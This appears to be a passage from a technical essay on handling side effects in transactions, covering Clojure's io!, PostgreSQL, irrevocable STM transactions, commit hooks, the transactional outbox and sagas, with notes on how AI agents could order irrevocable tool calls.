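According to Epic's documentation, the compiler does not verify `transacts` on functions marked `native`, whose bodies are in C++. Whoever writes such a function has to make sure that its effects can be undone.

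### Clojure's `io!`

In Clojure, a transaction is a block that begins with `dosync` and changes variables called refs. The language has no compile-time check for side effects. Clojure's *Refs and Transactions*, the official guide, says that side effects "should be avoided in transactions, since transactions will be retried", and offers the macro `io!` for functions that need protection:

```clojure
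(defn send-receipt [amount]
  (io! "send-receipt called inside a transaction"
    (send-email amount)))

(dosync
  (alter balance - 5)
  (send-receipt @balance))
```

Outside a transaction, `io!` runs the code it contains. Inside one, according to ClojureDocs, it throws an exception with the text as its message. It throws before `send-email` runs, so even the first attempt sends nothing. Unless the program catches the exception inside the transaction, the transaction aborts and the balance keeps its old value.

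Clojure's `io!` forbids code from running in a transaction, whereas C++'s `transaction_safe` permits it. A Clojure function without `io!` may run in any transaction, so whoever writes a function with a side effect has to mark it. When a programmer on a mailing list asked what use a macro was if it only threw an exception, zhuang and Klishin (2013) replied that it marks code with side effects and keeps it out of transactions. But most such code is unmarked. Clojure's `println` doesn't use `io!`, so a transaction can print a line on each attempt without throwing an exception. Tool annotations for AI agents likewise depend on the person who writes each tool.

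`io!` can also fail to block a marked function if a transaction runs it on another thread. Clojure ties a transaction to the thread that started it, and `io!` checks only the current thread. If a transaction starts a second thread that calls `send-receipt`, `io!` detects no transaction and the email goes out. Each rerun can start another thread and send another email.

### What PostgreSQL refuses, and what it doesn't undo

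Databases have a more limited version of the problem, because they know all their own statements in advance. In PostgreSQL, the developers decided for each statement whether it may run in a transaction block, which is the stretch between `BEGIN` and `COMMIT`. Most statements may, including ones that create or delete whole tables. A few may not:

| Statement | What it does | Why a transaction block cannot contain it |
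|---|---|---|
| `CREATE DATABASE` | copies the files of an existing database | a rollback would not remove the copied files reliably |
| `VACUUM` | reclaims space left by old rows | starts and commits transactions of its own |
| `CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY` | builds an index while other users keep writing | needs several transactions, one after another |

The server reports an error before such a statement does anything. It then ignores all further statements until the program ends the block, and discards the block's earlier changes. A programmer usually sees the error the first time the statement runs, because the error doesn't depend on the data or on what other users are doing.

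PostgreSQL allows the common operation `nextval` inside a transaction even though it never undoes the call. The function returns the next number from a sequence, a counter typically used to identify new rows. If a transaction receives 41 for a new order and then aborts, the next transaction gets 42, and no order ever has the number 41.

This was deliberate. If an abort returned 41 to the counter, a second transaction would have to wait until the first committed or aborted before taking a number. A sequence guarantees only that its numbers are different, so there can be gaps, which do no harm in most programs. A company that must number its invoices without gaps can keep a counter in an ordinary table, where an abort restores it, but its transactions then have to queue for that row.

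The gap can still cause trouble if a program sends out a number before the transaction commits. A shop's program might email a customer "Your order number is 41." If the transaction then aborts and the program runs it again, the database stores the order as number 42, and the customer's number matches no order.

The server cannot stop that email because it processes only the statements that the program sends to it. It also does not detect some outside actions that do pass through it. For example, an administrator can install a database function written in Python that contacts a mail server, and a transaction can call that function from an ordinary `SELECT`.

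PostgreSQL also doesn't rerun transactions automatically. When a conflict forces an abort, the program receives an error and has to start the transaction again. According to the manual, a correct retry must repeat both the statements and the logic that chose them. That logic is in the program, so the server can't rerun it.

### Client libraries that rerun a function

Several databases come with a client library that does this repetition. The programmer passes the logic to the library as a function, and the library reruns the function after a conflict, as an STM would. But the function is ordinary JavaScript, Go or Python and can do anything the language allows.

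Google's Firestore, a database often used for mobile apps, tries a transaction up to five times by default. Its documentation tells programmers that the transaction function may run more than once and should not change the application's state directly. They should return whatever they need from it and act after the commit. Firestore's library does enforce a different rule, throwing an error if a transaction reads after it writes. It can do this because each read and write is a call to the library, whereas an email is sent through another library that Firestore does not monitor.

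The Go library documentation for Spanner, another Google database, says that the function must not keep any state between calls. This rule covers milder mistakes than sending an email, such as adding each order the function reads to a list outside the transaction. After one rerun, that list contains every order twice.

MongoDB's `withTransaction` retries for up to two minutes. If an attempt fails, it calls the function again, but if a commit's outcome is unknown, it repeats only the commit. This avoids some unnecessary reruns, but a function that sends an email still sends it each time it is called.

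### One misplaced email

Suppose a programmer writes a bank transfer as a transaction that also emails the customer a warning if the new balance is below $20. A customer with $25 sends $10 to a friend just as a payment of $50 arrives. The first attempt at the transfer computes a balance of $15 and emails the warning. But the payment commits first, so the transfer reruns and leaves $65. The customer has already been sent a warning about a $15 balance that the account never had.

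In the 2015 version of C++, the compiler rejects a transaction that emails a warning when a customer runs low on money, even if no customer ever does. Moving the email after the commit may take a few minutes, or much longer if the email is sent from a function that many others call.

In Clojure, if the email function uses `io!`, the program starts and correctly handles transfers that leave at least $20 in the account. Any transfer that leaves less throws an exception, so the customer gets no false warning, but the friend gets no money either. The exception occurs with or without a conflict, so one test of such a transfer would have found the error.

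The same test passes with Firestore because a single user causes no conflicts, so the function runs once and sends one correct email. The mistake shows only if the balance is low and another change to the account forces a rerun.

The difference is large even with modest numbers. Assume that 2% of transfers leave a low balance, that 1% of transfers need a rerun, and that the two are independent. In a trial of 200 transfers under realistic load, the chance of missing the mistake is

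0.98^200 ≈ 0.02 with the run-time check, and

(1 − 0.02 × 0.01)^200 ≈ 0.96 with only the written advice.

If the bank handles 10,000 transfers a day, the run-time check blocks about 200 on the first day, so somebody will fix the program quickly. If the ban is only written advice, about two customers a day get a false or repeated warning, and each complaint looks like a glitch in the mail system.

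When a run-time check replaces a compile-time check, some transfers fail, and the bank depends on good tests and on programmers remembering to write `io!`. Replacing the run-time check with written advice is worse, because the mistake no longer produces an error and the false warnings could continue for years. If the misplaced action were a card payment instead of an email, two customers a day would be wrongly charged.

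| Enforcement | System | Who marks operations | What slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler refuses | Haskell | the libraries, through the `IO` type | functions with "unsafe" in their names |
| Compiler refuses | C++, 2015 design | programmers mark safe functions; the compiler infers some | some virtual functions; code exempted on purpose |
| Compiler refuses | Verse | programmers mark functions that can be rolled back | `native` functions with a wrong mark |
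| Error at run time | PostgreSQL | the database's developers, for each statement | sequence numbers; anything the program does outside the database |
| Error at run time | Clojure | the author of each function with side effects | every function without `io!`; work on other threads |
| Written rule; compilers may refuse | C++, 2026 white paper | the committee, in a list of library functions | depends on the compiler |
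| Written advice | Firestore, Spanner, MongoDB | nobody | any side effect outside the database |

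## Transactions that are guaranteed not to abort

Some systems ban sending an email inside a transaction because the transaction might abort after the email is sent. Another solution is to allow the email but guarantee that the transaction will commit. A transaction with this guarantee is called irrevocable, or "inevitable" in older papers, and may do things that the system cannot undo.

A guarantee not to abort is most useful when a transaction needs the result of an action. In Haskell, the shop that charged a card needed two transactions, and other threads could see the half-finished order between them. An irrevocable transaction can check the stock, charge the card and record the receipt as a single unit. Spear, Silverman and colleagues (2008), in *Implementing and Exploiting Inevitability in Software Transactional Memory*, give the similar example of a program that prints a question and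 then reads the user's answer. They also want transactions to be able to call library code that the programmer cannot recompile.

### Becoming irrevocable

A transaction can start in the ordinary optimistic way and switch just before its first irrevocable action. The design by Spear and colleagues has a function for this, which would change the missile example as follows:

```
atomic { if (n>k) { become_inevitable(); launch_missiles(); } S2 }
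```

The switch and the rest of the transaction work like this:

1. The transaction takes a token, of which the whole program has only one. If another transaction has the token, it waits.
2. It protects the variables it has read, so that no other transaction can commit a change to them, and locks the variables it intends to write.
3. It validates its reads. If any value has changed, it gives up its locks and the token and reruns from the start.
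4. If every value matches, it copies its logged writes into memory. It can no longer abort.
5. It performs the irrevocable action and continues. Any transaction that conflicts with it must wait or abort.
6. It commits and returns the token.

Protection has to come before validation. Otherwise another thread could change *n* just after the check.

Step 3 prevents the false launch, because the transaction finds the change to *n* and reruns before launching anything. Step 5 prevents the repeat launch, because a transaction that conflicts with `S2` has to give way.

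The guarantee covers conflicts but not crashes, so a power cut just after the charge still loses the receipt.

### Why only one can run at a time

Suppose shop A sells a lamp for $10 and shop B sells it for $12. Thread 1 copies A's price to B and tells customers by email that both shops charge $10. Thread 2 copies B's price to A and tells them that both charge $12. If both transactions could be irrevocable at once, this could happen:

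| Step | Thread 1 | Thread 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads A's price, $10 | |
| 2 | | reads B's price, $12 |
| 3 | becomes irrevocable, emails "$10 in both shops" | |
| 4 | | becomes irrevocable, emails "$12 in both shops" |
| 5 | must set B's price to $10, but thread 2 relies on $12 | |
| 6 | | must set A's price to $12, but thread 1 relies on $10 |

Each thread can finish only if the other aborts, and neither can abort. If they wait for each other, they wait forever. Running them one after the other could not have produced these two emails, because the second thread would have read the same price in both shops and sent the same email as the first.

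With a single token, thread 2 has to wait at step 4 until thread 1 commits. Thread 2 then finds that the $12 it read earlier is now $10, so it reruns without having sent anything.

Many pairs of transactions would never conflict like this, but the system usually cannot identify them in advance because it detects which variables a transaction needs only as the transaction runs. But Spear, Michael and Scott (2008) note in *Inevitability Mechanisms for Software Transactional Memory* that two transactions may both be irrevocable at once if an analysis of the code shows that they can never conflict.

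### What the other transactions lose

The limit applies to irrevocable transactions. Ordinary ones can carry on beside an irrevocable one, depending on how the system protects its reads.

The simplest method is a global lock that stops all other transactions. A global write lock is less restrictive because it lets read-only transactions commit. Spear and colleagues tested two refinements of the write lock. When a transaction switches to the mode in which it cannot abort, one refinement waits for all running transactions to finish, and the other, the "writer drain", waits only for those that are writing.

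Two finer methods also let other transactions write, as long as they avoid the variables that the irrevocable transaction has read. One puts a read lock on each of these variables, an idea that Welc, Saha and Adl-Tabatabai developed independently in *Irrevocable Transactions and their Applications* (2008). The other records the variables in a Bloom filter, a compact list that sometimes wrongly includes a variable but never omits one.

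Spear and colleagues compared these methods against the same STM without irrevocable transactions. They ran the first three tests on a 32-processor machine and the last on a four-core desktop.

| Workload | Threads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No irrevocable transactions; each thread uses its own memory, 20 locations per transaction | up to 32 | all methods within 10% of the plain STM, except the writer drain, which stopped scaling much earlier |
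| One thread always irrevocable; shared reads and separate writes, 100 locations per transaction | up to 32 | read locks and larger filters slightly slower than the plain STM; under the global write lock, extra threads added nothing |
| One thread always irrevocable; a search tree with a million elements | up to 32 | a modest gain at low thread counts, which shrank as threads were added; a loss from 24 threads |
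| A 3-D game with three threads moving objects and one drawing them | 4 | up to 25% more frames per second with irrevocable drawing; up to three times as many object updates with irrevocable updating |

Irrevocable transactions can be faster than ordinary ones because they can skip some of the record-keeping that an abort would need. A 64-bit filter for detecting conflicts reported so many false ones that it performed far worse than 4,096-bit filters.

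These transactions were short, and some of the game's drawing transactions took only 11 microseconds. Spear and colleagues cite Baugh and Zilles's argument that transactions with input or output tend to run for a long time and conflict with almost everything, so running others beside them gains little. They accept that this may be true of disk writes, but not of quicker calls.

The finer-grained methods also require the system to determine which memory the irrevocable code will access. If a transaction calls a library whose writes nobody can predict, only the global lock is safe.

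### No `retry` after the switch

The token stops other threads from forcing an abort, but the transaction's own code could still trigger one. Suppose an irrevocable transaction takes units from one stock, emails the customer that the order is complete, and then reaches a second stock with too few units. If it called `retry`, the email would be false, and the rerun could send another.

The irrevocable transaction can't solve the problem by waiting for more stock instead of aborting. Under a global write lock, no other transaction can commit a write until the irrevocable one finishes, so none can refill the second stock.

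Spear and colleagues therefore forbid `retry` after a transaction becomes irrevocable, and either the compiler or a run-time check has to enforce this. Calling `retry` before that point is harmless. The transaction should first take units from both stocks, calling `retry` if either is too low, and only then become irrevocable and send the email.

The slightly more permissive workshop version of their paper allows `retry` after the switch as long as the transaction has only read variables, because there is nothing to undo yet. Spear and colleagues also describe a special kind of nested transaction that could call `retry` even after an irrevocable action. But the nested transaction must not depend on anything the outer transaction has touched, and a compiler can't check this in general, so they expect it to be of little use.

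### Synchronized blocks in C++

The 2015 C++ design rejected `send_email` in an atomic block but accepted it in a `synchronized` block:

```cpp
synchronized {
  balance -= amount;
  send_email(balance);     // allowed
}
```

*Standard Wording for Transactional Memory Support for C++* (Luchangco, Maurer and Wong, 2014) defines these blocks as behaving as if one lock guarded them all. An earlier draft called them "relaxed transactions", but the study group changed the name because "transaction" meant different things to different people. Several committee members also wanted a replacement for locks without waiting for the machinery that undoes work after an exception.

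Instead of using a single lock, a compiler can run several synchronized blocks optimistically and switch one to irrevocable mode when it reaches an operation such as `send_email`. GCC does this with a library called libitm. According to libitm's *Internals*, the switching transaction claims a global "serial lock", waits for every other running transaction to finish, and then runs alone until it commits. This is the simplest of the methods above. If two transactions tried to switch at once, each could wait for the other to finish, so libitm lets only one of them wait.

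The library also uses this mode, much as Kung and Robinson proposed, for transactions that keep failing because of conflicts.

Synchronized blocks spare programmers the work of marking functions as safe, but they make a program's speed harder to predict. Zardoshti and colleagues complain that programmers cannot tell whether or when a synchronized block will stop all other transactions. A rarely used line that logs an error is enough to stop them. If sending an email takes 200 milliseconds, every other transaction in the program waits that long, and the program can send at most five emails a second from such blocks.

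A synchronized block also cannot cancel itself, whereas an atomic block can discard its work by throwing an exception. If a transfer in a synchronized block turns out halfway through to have insufficient funds, ordinary code has to restore the balances.

### Systems that wait instead of aborting

The one-at-a-time rule assumes that the system doesn't know in advance what each transaction will use. *Atomic RMI 2* (Siek and Wojciechowski, 2016) describes a system that does know, because programmers list the objects each transaction will use before the transaction starts. The objects can be on different machines.

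Each transaction receives a numbered ticket for every object on its list, all in one indivisible step. Transactions access each object in ticket order, waiting until their turn comes. In the lamp example, thread 1 would hold ticket 1 for both prices and thread 2 ticket 2. Thread 2 would read nothing until thread 1 had finished, so the two could not end up waiting for each other. A third transaction with other objects on its list could run at the same time, and it too could send an email.

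To reduce waiting, programmers can also state how many times a transaction will use an object. After the last use, the system passes the object to the next transaction before the first one commits. This reintroduces the risk of a forced abort, because if the first transaction's own code then aborts it, the second has used invalid data and must abort too. A programmer can prevent this by labelling the second transaction irrevocable, which makes it wait until the first has committed or aborted.

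Siek and Wojciechowski compared Atomic RMI 2 with HyFlow2, an optimistic system, using 64 to 1,024 clients on 16 machines. Between 60% and 89% of HyFlow2's transactions aborted at least once, while none of Atomic RMI 2's did. Atomic RMI 2 was also at least 9% faster when half or more of the operations were writes. When 90% were reads, Atomic RMI 2 was faster with few clients and HyFlow2 was faster with more than 512, until their performance converged at 1,024.

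A transaction can lose the guarantee in two ways. It aborts immediately if it uses an object more often than its programmer stated. And if a client stops responding, the objects it was using undo its changes and free themselves, because a crashed client would otherwise block them forever. A client that was only slow then has to abort, even if it has already sent an email.

### Replicated systems

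*Hybrid Transactional Replication* (Kobus, Kokociński and Wojciechowski, 2016) combines two ways of running transactions in services that keep a full copy of their data on each of several servers. Normally, one server runs a transaction optimistically and sends its reads and writes to the others. All the servers then check for conflicts, and the transaction may abort.

Irrevocable transactions use a different mode, in which the system sends the requests themselves to every server in the same order, and each server runs them. Only one irrevocable transaction runs at a time. Optimistic transactions can run alongside it but cannot commit until it finishes, so it never has to abort. The programmer may not use `retry` or a rollback inside an irrevocable transaction.

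The transaction must also be deterministic, or the copies would diverge. A transaction that asked a language model for a decision would usually not be deterministic, because two servers could get different answers.

This mode guarantees a commit but doesn't make an outside action happen only once. If five servers each run a transaction that sends an email, the customer gets five emails. The mode suits actions that every server should perform for itself, and Kobus and colleagues give the example of a local system call. For other actions, they suggest a global lock or token and a single server.

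### What an agent would have to hold

To get the same guarantee before sending an email, an agent would need to have an exclusive hold on everything its plan depends on and to know that no later step could fail.

Some services can grant such a hold and others cannot:

| The plan depends on | Can the agent hold it? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| a row in a database | yes, with a row lock | the lock ends if the connection drops |
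| money on a customer's card | usually, with an authorisation that reserves the amount | the authorisation expires |
| a hotel room or an airline seat | often, with a temporary reservation | the reservation expires |
| a shared document | sometimes, with a lock or by checking it out | other people may be able to override the lock |
| a price on a public website | no, unless the seller offers a binding quote | the price changes |
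| a recipient's mailbox | no | the email bounces |
| a colleague's agreement | no | the colleague reconsiders |

Most holds across company boundaries expire, because a hotel, for example, can't keep a room indefinitely for an agent that may have crashed. Atomic RMI 2 has timeouts for the same reason. An STM can let the token's owner take as long as it needs, but an agent has to finish before the first of its holds expires.

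Agents are also slow. A model that takes ten seconds between two tool calls keeps its reservations almost a million times as long as the game's fastest drawing transactions kept the token. A company could have its own agents share a single token, and some experimental agent runtimes do lock whole workflows, but the other agents would then spend much of their time waiting. Without a token, two agents could each reserve something the other needs, and both would be stuck until a reservation expired.

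Holds don't remove other kinds of failure. After the switch, an STM transaction that has performed its irrevocable action may have only memory operations left, which rarely fail. An agent's remaining steps are often tool calls. Take the earlier plan that sent about 1.5 emails on average, and suppose that half of its failures came from other people changing things and that holds prevent all of these. Each of the twenty steps after the email then succeeds 99% of the time instead of 98%, and the average is

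1/0.99^20 ≈ 1.2 emails.

When an agent changes its mind, it does the equivalent of calling `retry`. If it sends the email and then decides on a different plan, it has abandoned the transaction itself, and no reservation can prevent that. The harness would have to set the remaining steps before the email goes out and refuse any others.

An agent can come closest to the guarantee by first doing everything that might fail, including reserving what it needs, and taking the irrevocable action last. This works when the plan has only one such action. If a trip needs a flight from one company and a room from another, the agent can reserve both, but it has to confirm one before the other. The first confirmation is the plan's pivot, the step after which the agent can only go forward, and the plan then depends on the second company honouring its reservation.

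## Holding an action back until commit

An irrevocable transaction sends its email partway through and must then be guaranteed to finish. Deferral avoids this problem by having the transaction only record the email, which the system sends at or after commit. If the attempt aborts, the system discards the record and the customer receives nothing. In the earlier plan, where an email came before twenty other steps, the programmer could leave the email at the top, and it would still go out only after the other twenty steps.

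### Gray's redo log

Databases have long held irrevocable actions back until commit. For an ordinary update, a database changes the data and also writes a log record. For what Gray calls a "real" action, such as dispensing cash, he has the database write only the log record. When the transaction commits, the recovery system goes through the log and performs the action for the first time.

The system may crash halfway through this list and have to start again. Gray therefore gives each deferred action a name, such as a sequence number, so that the device can drop duplicates. This works only if the device keeps track of the numbers. A cash dispenser that has stored number 17 can ignore a second request with that number, but if it loses power after paying out and before storing the number, it will pay again when the request is repeated.

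Gray wanted programming languages to have this deferral built in. Whoever defined a new kind of operation would declare it real, and the log manager would then hold it back until commit.

### The output commit problem

Programs without transactions also need to hold back output if they recover from crashes by returning to a saved state. Suppose a shop's program prints a receipt with order number 41 for Ann and then crashes. It restarts from a checkpoint saved before Ann's order, processes the waiting orders in a different sequence, and gives number 41 to Bob, even though Ann still has a receipt with that number.

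Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues call this the output commit problem in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*. Before a system sends anything to the outside world, it must ensure that it can recover the state that produced the output despite any later failure. It must also save its inputs, because the outside world may not be able to send them again.

The simplest solution is to save a checkpoint before each output. If several processes exchange messages, they may all have to save their states together, and the output has to wait for the slowest. The alternative is to log every event that the program could not reproduce by itself, such as the order in which messages arrived, and replay the log after a crash. For an AI agent, the model's generated text would be such an event, so the runtime would have to save the text before sending an email based on it.

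Strom and Yemini's patent *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, filed in 1985, describes a way to wait less. Processes can act on messages and send new ones to each other before anything is logged. Each message carries a list of the earlier messages it depends on, and only output to the outside world has to wait until all the messages it depends on are in the log.

For example, an orders process handles its message 7 and sends a billing process a request to print a receipt. Billing handles this request as its own message 4, so the receipt depends on both messages. If the log contains the orders messages only up to number 6, the receipt has to wait, even though billing has finished its work. If the orders process crashes during this wait, billing may have to roll back too, but the receipt will not have been printed.

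Acknowledgements are output too. A terminal that receives "order received" may delete its own copy of the order, so the system must log the order before acknowledging it. The patent notes that waiting for the log can cause delays and timeouts. It suggests an early acknowledgement that lets the terminal send its next message, and a later one that lets it delete its copy.

### Commit hooks

In a transactional memory, a library can defer its output with hooks, which are functions that the system calls when a transaction commits or aborts. Harris (2004), in *Exceptions and side-effects in atomic blocks*, added them to an STM for Java that had previously banned most input and output. Printing from inside a transaction then works like this:

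1. The transaction calls the print function. The library stores the text in a buffer and registers its hooks with the STM.
2. When the body of the transaction ends, the STM calls a hook that checks whether the transaction may commit. If any library's check returns `false`, the transaction aborts.
3. The STM tries to commit the changes to memory.
4. If this succeeds, the STM calls the commit hook, which prints the buffered text. If not, it calls the abort hook, which throws the text away.

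By contrast, a transaction that needs input, such as a line from the keyboard, reads it immediately. If the transaction aborts, the abort hook puts the line back into a buffer, and the rerun reads it from there, so the user doesn't have to type it again.

Hooks require more work from library authors than automatic support would. Harris argues that the extra work is worthwhile because different devices need different treatment. For instance, a library may put back independent network packets in any order, but not the characters of a stream.

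In Haskell, a transaction can return an action to run after it commits. If two functions in the transaction each return a print, the first is lost unless the programmer combines them. With commit hooks, each function can queue its own output and the system keeps both. But hooks, like returned actions, run too late to prevent the commit.

### Finalizers

Schröder (2015), in *Durability and Contention in Software Transactional Memory*, modified GHC so that an action can run just before the commit and still prevent it. The new function takes a transaction and a finalizer, which is an `IO` action that receives the transaction's result:

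```haskell
atomicallyWithIO :: STM a -> (a -> IO b) -> IO b
```

One of Schröder's examples is a box office. The transaction takes the next ticket number from a shared counter, and the finalizer prints the ticket:

1. The system runs the transaction and logs its reads and writes as usual.
2. It locks the variables in the log and validates them. If a value has changed, the transaction reruns, and no ticket has been printed.
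3. It releases the locks but freezes the variables. Other transactions can still read the old values, but any transaction that tries to commit a change to them has to wait.
4. It runs the finalizer.
5. If the finalizer succeeds, the system commits the writes and unfreezes the variables. If the finalizer throws an exception, the system discards the writes, and the ticket number is still for sale.

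From step 3 on, the transaction has the same protection against conflicts as an irrevocable transaction. But several transactions can be in this state at once if they use different variables, because each has finished reading and writing memory before its irrevocable action starts.

The freeze can greatly slow a program. Every sale changes the same counter, so if printing takes two seconds, all the box offices together can sell only one ticket every two seconds. Schröder recommends keeping finalizers short or giving them a time limit. A finalizer may also run transactions, but it must not change a variable that the outer transaction used. If it tries to, the finalizer and the outer transaction would wait for each other, so the system detects this and aborts the outer transaction.

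An action can also take effect and then raise an exception. If the printer produces the ticket and then reports a paper jam, the program puts the number back on sale and prints it again for the next customer. Finalizers are safest for actions that either succeed or fail without any effect.

Schröder considered a more flexible design, `onCommit`, which lets any function inside a transaction add an action to a list. He rejected it because one function might save a new value to disk and another might then raise an error. The error would roll back memory but not the disk, and whoever combined the two functions would have no warning. A finalizer that performs two actions can fail in the same way, but both actions are visible in one place.

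### PostgreSQL's `NOTIFY`

PostgreSQL has a deferred action built in. A program can send `LISTEN new_order` to the server and then receive a message whenever another session uses `NOTIFY` on that channel:

```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO orders (id, item) VALUES (41, 'lamp');
NOTIFY new_order, '41';
COMMIT;
```

The server doesn't send the message when it reaches the `NOTIFY` line. It proceeds as follows:

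1. During the transaction, it keeps the message in a private list. A rollback discards the list.
2. Just before the commit, it copies the list into a queue that all sessions share.
3. After the commit, it wakes the listening sessions, which read the queue and pass the message to their programs. They skip any message whose transaction did not commit after all.

Notifications always arrive in the order their transactions committed, but emails that separate threads send after their commits may not. If a transaction sends the same message twice on one channel, listeners receive it once.

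But a notification can get lost. A program that is disconnected when the order commits never receives it, and a server crash empties the queue. `NOTIFY` is therefore good for prompting a program to check the orders table, but a shop should not use it as the only record of an email it has to send.

### The transactional outbox

To keep that record safe, programmers often store the email in the database itself, in a table called an outbox. One transaction writes both the order and the email:

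```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO orders (id, item) VALUES (41, 'lamp');
INSERT INTO outbox (id, recipient, body, sent)
  VALUES (907, 'ann@example.com', 'Your order number is 41.', false);
COMMIT;
```

A separate program, the relay, looks for rows not yet marked as sent. It gives each email to the mail server and then sets `sent` to `true`. The relay can use `NOTIFY` to detect new rows quickly, as long as it also checks the table from time to time.

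This is much the same as Gray's redo log, except that the programmer builds it from an ordinary table. It also prevents the earlier mistake in which a customer received an order number that matched no order, because aborting the transaction removes both the order and the email with the number 41.

The effect of a crash depends on when it happens:

| Moment of the crash | What the database contains afterwards | Emails sent in the end |
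|---|---|---|
| before the commit | neither row | none, and no order |
| during the commit | both rows or neither | one with an order, or none without |
| after the commit, before the relay reads the row | the order and an unsent email | one |
| after the relay reads the row, before it sends | the order and an unsent email | one |
| after the mail server accepts the email, before the relay marks the row | the order and an email still marked unsent | two |
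| after the relay marks the row | the order and a sent email | one |

If the relay crashes after sending an email but before marking its row as sent, it finds the row still marked unsent when it restarts and sends the email again. Marking the row first would prevent the duplicate, but if the relay then crashed before sending, the email would never be sent. The relay cannot send the email and mark the row atomically, because the mail server is not part of the database's transaction.

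Most designers prefer a duplicate to a lost message, so they have the relay send each message before marking it as sent. This is called at-least-once delivery, and it assumes that the relay always restarts and that the mail server eventually accepts the message. If the relay sends a hundred emails and marks them all in one transaction to save time, a crash just before that transaction commits causes it to send all hundred again. Two relays running at once can also send the same email unless each locks the rows it is working on.

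A message sent more than once has the effect of a single delivery only if the receiver ignores duplicates. The relay can send the row's number, 907, as an idempotency key, which works for a payment service that checks such keys but not for a person's mailbox.

### System calls inside transactions

All of these methods need a programmer to decide which actions to defer. Two projects in 2009 tried to make this decision for system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to open files, send data and so on.

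*xCalls* (Volos, Tack and colleagues, 2009) provides replacement functions for 27 common operations. They perform each action as early as possible, so that the program can detect errors early, but defer any action that the program could not reverse. Network sends and file deletions wait until commit. File writes happen immediately, and the library restores the old contents if the transaction aborts.

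They also sorted all 284 Linux system calls by the treatment each would need:

| Treatment | Number of calls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| none, because the call only reads | 88 | asking for the program's process number |
| defer until commit | 66 | setting the system clock |
| perform now and reverse after an abort | 97 | changing the current directory |
| run in an irrevocable transaction | 33 | sending a command to a device |

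Of the 196 calls that needed any special handling, 163 could run without an irrevocable transaction. Volos and colleagues converted three large programs (a database, a name server and a media player), and none of them used any of the other 33 calls inside a transaction.

The speed depended on how much the threads had been blocking each other. On a 16-core machine, two workloads with heavy competition for locks ran 16% and 70% faster, while another ran slower. In a small single-threaded test, the STM itself made memory reads 2 to 8 times slower and writes 5 to 12 times slower.

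The library hides a transaction's file changes only from threads of the same program, so another program may read a new line in a file just before an abort removes it. *Operating Systems Should Provide Transactions* (2009) describes TxOS, a modified version of Linux that builds transactions into the operating system. TxOS hides the effects of a transaction's system calls from all other programs, and from hardware devices, until the transaction commits. It supported about 150 system calls. Installing OpenSSH as a single transaction took about 10% longer than installing it normally.

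### Questions that need an answer

A transaction can defer a message only if it can commit without the reply. Suppose a transaction must ask a supplier "Do you have two lamps?" before it can accept an order. If the system holds the question back until commit, the transaction never commits, because it is waiting for an answer to a question that hasn't been sent. Volos and colleagues acknowledge that deferred sends rule out two-way communication, and leave calls that need it to irrevocable transactions.

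A finalizer can ask the user to confirm or cancel a transaction, but it cannot change the transaction's data in response. In another of Schröder's examples, a cash machine calculates the customer's new balance, and the finalizer displays it and asks for confirmation. If the customer says yes, the machine pays out, and if not, the withdrawal is rolled back. Nothing else can change the balance while the customer decides, so the figure on the screen stays correct, but a payment into the account has to wait. If the customer decides to withdraw $40 instead of $60, the finalizer cannot change the account, because the transaction has already used it, so the program has to cancel and start again.

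A program can also request the result before the transaction starts, as with the clock, or between two transactions, as with the order marked `Charging`. An agent runtime that holds back tool calls has the same difficulty whenever the model needs a call's result to choose its next step.

### Failures after the commit

Most deferred actions run too late to cancel the transaction, so the program needs another way to handle their failures. If a customer mistypes an email address, the relay could retry the confirmation email forever. It therefore needs a retry limit, after which it marks the message as failed and alerts a person or starts another transaction to deal with the order.

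In xCalls, the program receives the error from a deferred call only after the transaction ends. If a transaction deferred several calls, some may have succeeded and others failed, and the program has to check which. Volos and colleagues considered having the operating system guarantee that deferred calls succeed, but decided against it because the guarantee would prevent later versions of the system from introducing new kinds of failure. The system could still make failures rarer by reserving memory and other resources in advance.

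A programmer can likewise catch some failures before the commit. The shop can check that the address is well formed and that the bank will authorise the payment. But a mailbox may fill up after the check and before the email is sent.

### Two services and one trip

Deferring two actions doesn't make them happen together. Suppose an agent's runtime holds back a flight booking and a hotel booking until the plan is complete, and then sends both. If each company refuses 1% of bookings, independently of the other, the chances are:

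- both succeed: 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01%
- exactly one succeeds: 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.98%
- neither succeeds: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%

Almost every failure leaves the traveller with half a trip.

Databases solve this with two-phase commit, which Gray compares to a wedding. The coordinator, like the minister, first asks each participant whether it is ready. A participant that answers "I do" can no longer back out. The coordinator then tells them all to commit if everyone agreed, or to abort if any refused.

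Two-phase commit requires every participant to support a prepare step, in which it confirms that it can commit, as well as the commit itself. When Harris tried to join an STM transaction to a transaction in an external database, each system committed independently and neither had a separate prepare step. He had to add one to the database's transaction manager. PostgreSQL supports two-phase commit, but not for a transaction that has used `NOTIFY`.

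Companies have a further reason not to offer two-phase commit to strangers. An airline that has agreed to commit must keep the seat until it hears the decision, whereas it can let an ordinary reservation expire. Without two-phase commit, the airline may accept its booking and the hotel refuse, and the agent then has to cancel the flight or find another hotel.

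## Compensation and the order of steps

When the airline accepts the agent's booking but the hotel refuses, cancelling the flight is a compensation, and the agent could have planned it before booking anything. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed organising long database transactions this way and called them sagas. A saga consists of short steps that commit one by one, and the programmer supplies a compensation for each step in case a later one fails.

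### Sagas

A single transaction that runs for hours either makes other users wait for its data or keeps aborting because they change it. Each step of a saga is a short transaction, so nobody waits long.

Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, give a formal definition. A saga has steps T1 to Tn, and every step except the last has a compensation, C1 to Cn−1. Once the first step has committed, the saga may end in only two ways:

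- T1, T2, …, Tn, if every step commits
- T1, T2, …, Tk, Ck, …, C2, C1, if the saga aborts after step k

Suppose T1 books a flight, T2 a hotel and T3 a train. If the train is full, the permitted history is T1, T2, C2, C1, where C2 cancels the hotel and C1 cancels the flight. The failed train booking needs no compensation because it never committed. The last step of a saga never needs compensation, since the whole saga commits when that step does.

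The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the hotel gave a discount to the airline's passengers, the agent should cancel the room before the flight.

The program running the saga must log committed steps on disk so that it can determine which ones to compensate after a crash. Like Gray's undo operations, a compensation must also be safe to repeat, or the customer could receive the same refund twice after a crash.

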